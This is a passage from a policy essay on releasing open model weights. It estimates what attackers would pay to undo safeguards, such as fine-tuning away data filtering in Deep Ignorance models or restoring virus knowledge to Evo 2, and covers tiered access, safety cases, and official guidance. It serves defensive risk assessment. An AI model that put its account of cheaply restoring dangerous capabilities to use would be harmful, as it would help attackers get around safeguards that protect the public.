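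A developer whose model is ahead of its open rivals and dangerous when altered has to show that altering it would cost an attacker too much. None of the three companies made that case in full. Moonshot came closest by removing material, but it measured the skill that remained, not the cost of restoring what was lost. The filtered models that AISI helped to test withstood about $200 of fine-tuning, while OpenAI's assumed attacker can spend at least 5,000 times as much. A developer could therefore make this argument only about much poorer attackers, and would have to explain why richer ones wouldn't share their results.

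Worst-case fine-tuning could supply some of the missing evidence if developers recorded what the model could do at several levels of spending. OpenAI plotted biology scores against training steps, but not against money. A developer could reasonably cite cost as a reason to release the weights if the model became dangerous only after $500,000 of specialist training. If $500 were enough, the developer would know to keep the weights private, however well the model refused harmful requests at release.

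### Release by tiers

Tiered release would set conditions for each level of capability instead of leaving each developer to choose its own comparison. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommends opening a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be reduced enough. The conditions would get stricter as models became more capable. Staged release concerns how quickly a developer widens access to a single model. The two can be combined, with a model's tier determining which stages it must go through.

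One reason for tiers is that open models vary so much in size. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others, and a rule strict enough for the largest would be pointless for the smallest. Fixed tiers would also address the weakness in the Inkling argument, because a rival's release would not lower the conditions for the next developer. The tiers would still have to allow for cases where withholding a model achieves nothing because an equally dangerous one is already public.

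Getting every developer to use the same tiers is the harder problem, and a voluntary system would mostly restrain those who were already careful. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that Meta released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

Petropoulos and colleagues, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, suggest that only verified users with approved purposes might receive the weights of some future models. This would keep more of the benefits of open release than a closed service would, since a hospital or laboratory could still run the model on its own machines. But each user would hold a complete copy, and a leak from any one of them would make the weights public.

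## When the training data is the thing withheld

The $200 estimate for undoing pretraining data filtering covers only computing. The researchers who ran that attack already had 24,453 scientific papers on the right subject, including those specialists had used to write the test questions. A real attacker would have to find or assemble a similar collection. A developer who publishes a filtered model can make this harder by withholding the documents that the filter removed.

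### What good examples cost

O'Brien and colleagues think data may become the main obstacle for an attacker, because extra training steps take little compute but achieve little without suitable text. They don't expect filtering to withstand an attacker with an unlimited supply of good documents. When they announced the work, they said they hoped filtering would be enough against "data-scarce actors".

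The researchers based their tests on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions and papers. They say its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer from this that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help.

The original source, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), uses the $200,000 figure more narrowly, as the cost of 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. That is about $48 a question, so the 1,520 biology questions would account for about $73,000 if they all cost the same. An attacker mostly needs the list of biology papers rather than the questions, and those papers come from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

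An attacker could also skip much of the work that made the exam expensive, because they would have no reason to pay people to remove dangerous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers helped check the whole set against export controls.

In other ways the figure may be too low. Li and colleagues chose harmless material, and the dangerous equivalent may be harder to find or unpublished. An attacker can't openly advertise for biologists, and may also need something like the exam to check what the altered model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly hazardous collection to take more expertise to build, but they add that nobody knows much about how the effort put into it affects what a model learns. A small, messy collection might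 work nearly as well as a careful one.

The $200,000 is therefore a weak guide to what an attacker would pay, but even a tenth of it would be 100 times the cost of the computing.

### What the researchers published and what they kept

O'Brien and colleagues published almost everything from the project.

| Material | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| 18 trained models, filtered and unfiltered | Anyone |
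| The general training text, about 499 million documents | Anyone, with nothing filtered out |
| Code for filtering and testing | Anyone |
| The documents that the filter removed, as a separate collection | Nobody outside the project |
| The 24,453 WMDP biology papers | People who register |
| The WMDP questions | Anyone, except for 122 biology questions that experts considered sensitive |

They held back the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". Publishing them would probably have done little damage, because the experiment used a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. The proxy does seem to track that knowledge, though. Two models scored about as well on the 122 unpublished questions as on the public ones, both before and after Li and colleagues suppressed the models' knowledge of the subject. The release is best read as a rehearsal for cases where a developer's filter has removed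 something truly dangerous.

In this case, withholding the documents adds only moderate effort. O'Brien and colleagues describe the training text they published as unfiltered, so the removed documents should still be in it. They aren't labelled, however, so anyone who wanted the collection would have to repeat the sorting. The original run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost up to about $8,600 to rent at $3 an hour. That is 43 times the cost of the fine-tuning, but the two together come to less than the $10,000 budget assumed earlier for a lone amateur, before labour.

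The collection would also be a poor one. The stricter filter removed about 35 million documents in the main phase of training. It used a list of 6,178 technical terms, and the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In a test set where a little over a third of the documents were relevant, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Relevant documents are much rarer on the open web, so most of the 35 million are probably ordinary biology and medicine. The 24,453 WMDP papers are a far more concentrated source, which people can get by filling in a form.

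SecureBio's form asks for a name, an email address, institutional affiliations and a list of collaborators. Applicants with no affiliation can enter "N/A". They agree not to share the papers beyond their collaborators, and SecureBio invites them to write if nothing has arrived within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a background check. A determined person could give a false name, but registration creates a record, deters people who are merely curious, and helps keep the labelled set out of the automated web crawls that supply text for training new models. That seems about right for papers that are individually harmless and already public, but it would be far too little for a collection that was dangerous in itself.

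### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2, the model of DNA sequences, excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that such exclusions slow or deter attackers but don't block them, since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on public data. It describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and recovered part of the capability the exclusion was meant to prevent.

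Another group found that recovery could be very cheap. Scale AI, whose researchers took part, reports that a seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 needed only 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100 and so cost at most about $3. The team had trained the model on relatives of the test viruses, and it generalised to them. An attacker may therefore not need the exact data that a developer left out.

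Evo 2 already contained some of the knowledge that excluding the data was meant to keep out. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), the same project's paper, the researchers also made predictions from the activity inside Evo 2 without fine-tuning it. They predicted the effects of mutations, and how severe a disease a virus causes, about as well as with a model trained without the exclusion.

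These tests measured predictions about viruses, which are far from designing or making one. They are stronger evidence about how well excluding the data works as a safeguard, since it added almost nothing to the cost of recovering the predictions.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* acknowledges that filtering has worked better in language models. One likely reason is that withheld genetic data takes less effort to find and add back. Public records of genetic sequences normally name the organism they come from, while relevant passages of text are scattered among hundreds of millions of unlabelled documents.

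### Access by tiers

A data owner can set stricter access conditions for more dangerous material instead of publishing or withholding everything. Li and colleagues suggested this approach for models in 2024. Ordinary users would get a version with dangerous knowledge suppressed, and approved users such as virologists would get the full version through a controlled service.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant in which the provider of a closed model keeps the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and gives the model access to it only when serving trusted users. This works because a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. An open-weight developer could similarly publish the filtered weights and give the removed documents only to vetted laboratories.

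Biology already has a system of roughly this kind. Biohub, a biology research organisation, has a 2026 form called *Request for Research Access* for people who want to use its models and tools with restricted keywords or sequences. Approval can take up to 30 days, which gives reviewers time to check an applicant but can also delay an honest researcher by a month.

Tiers work less well when approved users take copies away. If 500 laboratories hold the data and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. The owner can reduce this risk by having researchers work with the data on the owner's computers, though this is less convenient.

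Access tiers also can't do much about data that is already public. A viral genome that people have been downloading for years is as hard to recall as a set of published model weights. Restrictions are more useful for unpublished data, such as new laboratory measurements, but the owner has to impose them before the first release.

### Checking a filter without seeing its rejects

Outsiders have good reasons to want the removed documents. A filter can miss dangerous material or remove useful science, and a benchmark score may not reveal either mistake. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues complained that developers who reported filtering their data for safety didn't describe their methods, how much they had removed or what effect it had. They noted that companies avoid discussing training data partly to protect trade secrets and partly because they fear copyright suits. A company could therefore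 cite safety to justify secrecy it wanted for these other reasons.

But a labelled collection of dangerous documents saves an attacker the work of finding them, and it saves more work when the filter is accurate. The crude list of terms flagged 35 million documents, most of them irrelevant. For another version of the model, the researchers added a program that checked each flagged document and removed only the clearest cases. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase, or about 4 million. A perfect filter for dangerous biology would produce a small collection that would be very useful to an attacker, so its owner would have to guard it.

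Much of the checking doesn't require that library. The October 2026 challenge to the filtering results used the published models and the public WMDP questions. In that work, researchers rewrote the models' weights to change how fast the models learned. Trying a different filter also requires the training text and money to train a new model. Training one of these models took about 15,600 processor-hours, which would cost $39,000 to $47,000 at the rental prices used earlier. To measure the filter's mistakes, a developer could let a few outside experts read a random sample of the removed documents under supervision and publish the error rates.

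A developer with truly dangerous material couldn't simply follow the example of the *Deep Ignorance* release. Anyone with both the unfiltered text and a working filter can reproduce the removed collection, so the developer would have to withhold the text or the filter as well as the collection. Withholding the text would prevent others from retraining the model, while withholding the filter would prevent them from seeing exactly how it works, although they could still judge its results through supervised sampling. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Li and colleagues published neither their list of blocked terms nor a record of which paper each question was based on, so O'Brien's team had to build a new list with the help of a language model.

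### AI systems that search and sort

All of this assumes that finding the right documents is hard, but AI systems are now good at searching and sorting scientific literature. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 24,453 papers would need about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that would cost about $100,000. A program can do the same sorting for a small fraction of that.

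The WMDP project had automated some of this by early 2024. For the cybersecurity part, Li and colleagues gathered passages from the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword, had a language model rate their relevance, and kept only those that scored at least nine out of ten. *Deep Ignorance* filtered hundreds of millions of documents using only a list of terms and a small classifier. The objection is therefore largely right about public documents. If the only obstacle is that they are scattered, a developer should assume that it is already modest and will shrink.

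AI sorting helps less with judging whether a document is correct. These programs recognised a paper's subject but didn't check whether its results were sound or whether it left out a step that a specialist would know. A model trained on a collection full of mistakes could give confident wrong answers, and an amateur might not notice. An AI system able to catch such mistakes would have to know the subject well, so the attacker could ask it for help and wouldn't need the filtered model. The filter would then fail as a protection, whatever the documents cost to collect.

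Searching also can't find data that nobody has published. A developer who counts data as part of the circumvention cost therefore needs to know where the removed material came from. For public documents, the developer can estimate what it would cost to find and sort them today and expect that cost to fall. Much of the security material that Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro may be public, since hacking exercises and write-ups of old flaws are easy to find. Unpublished laboratory data can stay expensive to obtain for much longer, until someone leaks it or repeats the work.

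## How to write the judgement down

Nobody can check a developer's claim that a safeguard is "hard enough to break" without knowing who might try, what they could spend and what period the claim covers. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why vague claims about security are hard to correct. Although a break-in shows that a system is insecure, no observation can show that it is secure, because it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

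A prediction that a protection will fail can't be proven wrong unless it has a deadline. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who thinks such passwords are unsafe can still reply that thieves haven't attacked his account yet. The opposite claim, that a protection is sufficient, is easier to refute because one successful attack is enough, though no number of failed attacks can confirm it.

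When a developer is considering publishing weights, a critic who says that somebody will eventually strip out the safeguards can't be proved wrong, because the prediction has no deadline. Breaking the safeguards would disprove a developer's claim that they are strong enough, but this might happen only after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

Herley also worries that precautions pile up, because a new attack is a reason to add one but no event is a reason to drop one. Following the usual advice to memorise a different random password for each of 100 accounts might mean remembering as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Similarly, a developer who underestimates attackers will learn of the mistake when an attack succeeds, but no event will reveal the mistake if the developer overestimates them and withholds a harmless model.

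Comparing outcomes doesn't always help. As Herley points out, passengers on a ship with lifeboats fare no better than passengers on a ship without them until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to find out whether a precaution works. Mass violence committed with an AI model's help is probably rarer still, so a few years without any after a model's release are weak evidence about the model's safeguards.

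Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. The conditions have to be more specific than "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because a defender can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. "Sufficiently onerous", which is how Casper and colleagues describe the aim of tamper resistance, is also too vague unless it comes with a budget. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) adds that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. A developer whose safeguard is broken by a $300 attack would then replace "resists tampering" with a narrower claim that is still true.

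### What to include

The written judgement should start with the capability, described by a test that someone else could run. "Help with hacking" is too broad, because an altered model may be good at some parts of hacking and useless at others.

The developer should next list the classes of attacker, with a budget and a motive for each. The motive matters because the profitability test works only for attackers who want money. The developer should also name the attackers that the safeguard won't stop. Admitting that an intelligence agency could undo it does the developer little harm and prevents a misunderstanding.

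For each class, the developer gives the cheapest known way to get the capability and its cost as a range, with the date and currency. Computing, data and labour belong on separate lines because their prices change at different rates. Neither a number of training steps nor a score like those Common Criteria evaluators award is enough, because a reader can't compare either with a budget.

The statement should also identify who would pay this cost and how likely that person is to share the altered model. It should include the price of the attacker's best alternative, because that price limits how much protection the safeguard can add.

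The developer also has to state the period the judgement covers. The weights will still be in circulation when that period ends, so the developer has to explain why the danger will be tolerable afterwards. For example, defenders may have fixed the systems at risk by then, or other open models may have the same ability.

Confidence is best given as a probability, because outsiders can then check, over many releases, whether the things a developer called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. They can't check a single forecast this way.

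Finally, the developer lists the events that would reopen the decision. The developer can't bring the weights back, but it can still close the download page, warn the people at risk or hold back the next model. Some of these events should count in favour of openness, to avoid the build-up of precautions that worries Herley. For example, if an equally capable model without the safeguard has been public for two years and fraudsters have made no use of it, the developer could drop the safeguard. This works only for common kinds of misuse, where two years without misuse are evidence of low risk.

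### From attacker effort to expected harm

Other industries record such judgements in safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper describes inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and control cases, in which the developer argues that safeguards contain it. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers of current systems have largely relied on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI made an inability argument for gpt-oss.

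A developer whose model is dangerous when altered needs a safety case based on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an imaginary company with a hosted assistant. Its main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. Smaller claims support this, each with its own evidence, so a critic can say exactly which claim is wrong. One supporting claim is that the red team, whose job is to break the safeguards, is more competent than the attackers. Another is that the company will correct a dangerous deployment within a month.

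The attackers in this case are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write a representative set of the harmful requests such a person would need to make. Each member of the red team tries to get answers to them, and the company records how many requests each member has gotten answered as time passes. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add.

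The company then estimates the yearly harm:

Expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the damage from a successful one. p(t) is the chance that someone who works for t days succeeds, and f(t) is the distribution of attackers by how many days they are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

In the written judgement, safeguards count as added time. Suppose a novice needs r answers and could use Q of them a day. Without safeguards, the work takes r/Q days. With them, it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. Novices who persist to the end have the same chance of success either way, but fewer will persist that long.

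As a simplified example, suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 10 | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40 | 4 |

The assistant leads to 3.8 more successful attacks a year without safeguards (4 − 0.2) and 0.8 more with them. The company multiplies 0.8 by the damage per attack and compares the result with its threshold.

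Much of this argument fails for published weights. On a hosted assistant, novices have to keep getting past the safeguards, and bans and repairs slow them down. Once somebody posts an altered copy of an open-weight model, every later novice is in the bottom row. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, expected harm took three months to cross the threshold because attacks take time to prepare, so a company that reacts within one month is early enough. A publisher of weights cannot make that correction. Clymer and colleagues also expect the safeguards to stay in place partly because nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them, which is plainly untrue of refusal training in a model that anyone can download.

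A publisher can still use the harm calculation after replacing E(r) with the one-time cost of altering the model and adding the chance that someone shares the altered model. Clymer and colleagues note that measures outside the model can lower the other terms by reducing either the damage from a successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. The publisher can keep working on those measures after release.

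### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers and the assumptions, and then describes the safeguards. It gathers evidence, with outside help, and plans regular reassessment. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

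The institute distinguishes between safeguards that keep attackers away from a system, safeguards that stop attackers who have reached it, and safeguards that keep the others effective over time. Only safeguards built into the model remain after publication, so regular reassessment can inform later releases but can't fix this one.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both published weights and hosted models. For each danger, it recommends writing a threat profile that describes the attacker, the tasks involved, the model's part in them and the resulting harm. The developer then estimates the likelihood and size of the harm, compared with what the attacker could do with existing tools.

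For each red-team exercise, NIST suggests recording the goal and the team's expertise, resources, time and access. A reader can estimate a rough cost from those details. The developer should compare the team's skills and means with those of a real attacker and, if the attacker would have more, make the team's task easier to compensate. NIST also wants developers to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. The highest level is direct access to the weights. The record ends with the remaining risk and the basis for judging it acceptable. NIST's guide is still a draft, and Digital Policy Alert's page on the *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models* lists it as in consultation, although NIST stopped taking comments in March 2025.

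The EU's code of practice has more force. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must test models with methods that match the abilities of people who might misuse them, such as fine-tuning. For an open-weight developer, that comes close to a duty to test an altered version of its model. Signatories must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before they deploy a model, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that they send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the measures against them before they put the model on the market.

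The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) shows that the code requires signatories to name the attackers that their protections against theft and unauthorised release should stop. Those protections are irrelevant when the developer publishes the weights, but a company could easily also name the attackers that its protections against tampering should stop.

The report to the AI Office matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a recall can't remove copies from private machines. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the enforcement powers that the European Commission gained on August 2, 2026.

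Experts can also rate the safeguards directly. AISI published a table in which its technical researchers rated ways of managing open-weight risk, and called the ratings their "best guess". They thought two of the most important were choosing training data carefully to reduce the danger and giving auditors full access to measure it. They said later research could change this view.

Such ratings help a developer decide what to work on first. They don't show whether a particular model is safe to publish, because they don't refer to any model, attacker or budget. No event could prove a rating of "important" wrong. The raters' employer had just helped to produce some of the best evidence for filtering training data, so a second group of experts might have ranked filtering lower. It would be more useful for the same researchers to estimate something narrower, such as the chance that a tester with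 $10,000 will undo a certain filter within a month, because someone could check their estimates by running the test.

### A statement for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of Alder, an imaginary model with 70 billion parameters. The company trained Alder without specialist material on the equipment that controls water plants. It has decided in advance to accept at most $15 million a year in added harm. All the numbers are invented.

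| Part | The company's statement |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into the control systems of small water plants, shown by completing at least 20 of 40 tasks on simulated plants |
| Attackers the safeguard should stop | Small extortion gangs that want money and can spend up to $10,000 on the model |
| Attackers it won't stop | A few large gangs with $1 million or more |
| Cheapest known path | Collecting the missing documents and fine-tuning the model on them |
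| Cost in December 2026 | $25,000 to $90,000, made up of $2,000 to $10,000 for computing, $15,000 to $50,000 for documents and $8,000 to $30,000 for labour |
| Who pays and who can copy | The first person pays; anyone can copy the result if that person posts it |
| Best alternative | Hiring a specialist for about $40,000; no other open model completes more than eight tasks |
| Period | 12 months, after which the company expects other open models to have the same skill |
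| Confidence | 81% that small gangs won't get the capability from Alder in that time |
| What would reopen the decision | A tester restores the skill for under $10,000, a working altered copy appears online, or another open model completes 20 tasks |

The 12-month period is based on the cost of tampering. If that cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, as the cost of retraining GPT-2 did, the lower end of the range would reach $10,000 after 12 months.

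The 81% comes from two estimates. The company thinks that about 100 people, mostly engineers at water plants, could afford to retrain Alder and would like a model that knows their equipment. It gives each of them a one in 1,000 chance of retraining Alder and posting the result within the year. It also estimates a 10% chance that somebody finds and shares a much cheaper method that its testers missed. The chance that neither happens is 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.9, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance that the small gangs get the capability.

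If they do, the company expects them to carry out 80 more successful attacks a year, each costing the victims $500,000 on average, for a total of $40 million. 19% of that is about $7.4 million. The large gangs can pay for the retraining themselves, but they already employ specialists, so the company expects only ten more attacks from them, or $5 million of harm. The total is $12.4 million, which is under the limit, so the company can publish. The total slightly overstates the harm because it treats an altered copy as available from the first day.

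If 300 engineers are interested instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the chance that the small gangs get the capability rises to 33%, and the expected harm rises to $18.3 million. The company should then keep the weights private, even though the safeguard costs as much to break as before.

The conclusion changes at about 180 engineers. Few companies could estimate the number of such people well enough to distinguish 100 from 180, so a careful reader would treat this release as undecided. NIST recommends leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the limit, and a larger one when the harm is more severe or less certain. If the company wanted its estimate to stay below $7.5 million, which is half the limit, Alder would fail even with 100 engineers.

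The company could offer the engineers a hosted version with the missing knowledge, so they have less reason to retrain the public one. Even if nobody retrained the public version, the estimate would fall only to $9 million, because the large gangs and the undiscovered method would remain. To get the estimate below $7.5 million, the company would also have to help the plants improve their defences before it published the weights.

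### False precision, price lists and wishful estimates

A figure such as $12.4 million can look far more exact than the guesses behind it. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Published measurements can be just as unstable. For example, the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking ranged from $24 to $954, depending on how FAR.AI counted.

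Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesses. Somebody who calls Alder "low risk" has also assumed something about how many engineers will retrain it, but nobody else can see what. The figure of 180 is more useful than the $12.4 million, because a reader who knows the water industry can judge whether the true number is likely to be higher. Rounding also helps, as does a margin that grows with the uncertainty, which METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) also includes. But cautious assumptions at every step can add up to a false alarm. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which keep "crying wolf" would burden companies needlessly.

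Publishing the cheapest way to break a model's safeguards, and what it costs, could also help attackers choose a target. Timm and colleagues shared their full transcripts only with the companies concerned, which could still fix their hosted models. A publisher of weights can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a careless description could do harm for years.

Readers need to know the cost of breaking the safeguards, the resources the attacker is assumed to have and the test result, but not the method. NIST accepts that developers should leave out details that would make a safeguard ineffective, and the UK AI Security Institute suggests giving the full justification to outside reviewers and a redacted version to the public. Even the cost alone could help attackers, since a gang that learns a model costs $500 to alter knows which model to start with. But if a developer thinks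 that figure is too dangerous to print, that is a good reason not to publish the weights, because keeping it secret would protect people only until someone else tried to alter the model.

The most serious objection is that the person filling in the form can manipulate the result. A company that wants to publish Alder, and privately believes that 200 engineers are interested, can write down 150 and pass without anyone noticing. It can also hire weak testers, give them a week, and truthfully report that they failed to break the safeguards.

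Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary company that hires contractors who are skilled at getting past safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also runs a public competition that pays only for successful attacks. None of the testers should own shares in the company or have any other reason to want the release to go ahead. NIST similarly recommends choosing red teams partly for their independence.

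The estimates need other checks. The company can set its limit and its test before it sees any results, and list every test it ran, including those with unwelcome results. It can let outsiders rerun the calculation with their own numbers. NIST also suggests comparing earlier predictions with what happened after release, which would gradually expose a company that always guesses low. A first release has no such record, and there may never be a useful one for mass violence. In those cases, an outside reviewer should set the values of the most uncertain numbers, because the company has the least to lose if they are wrong.
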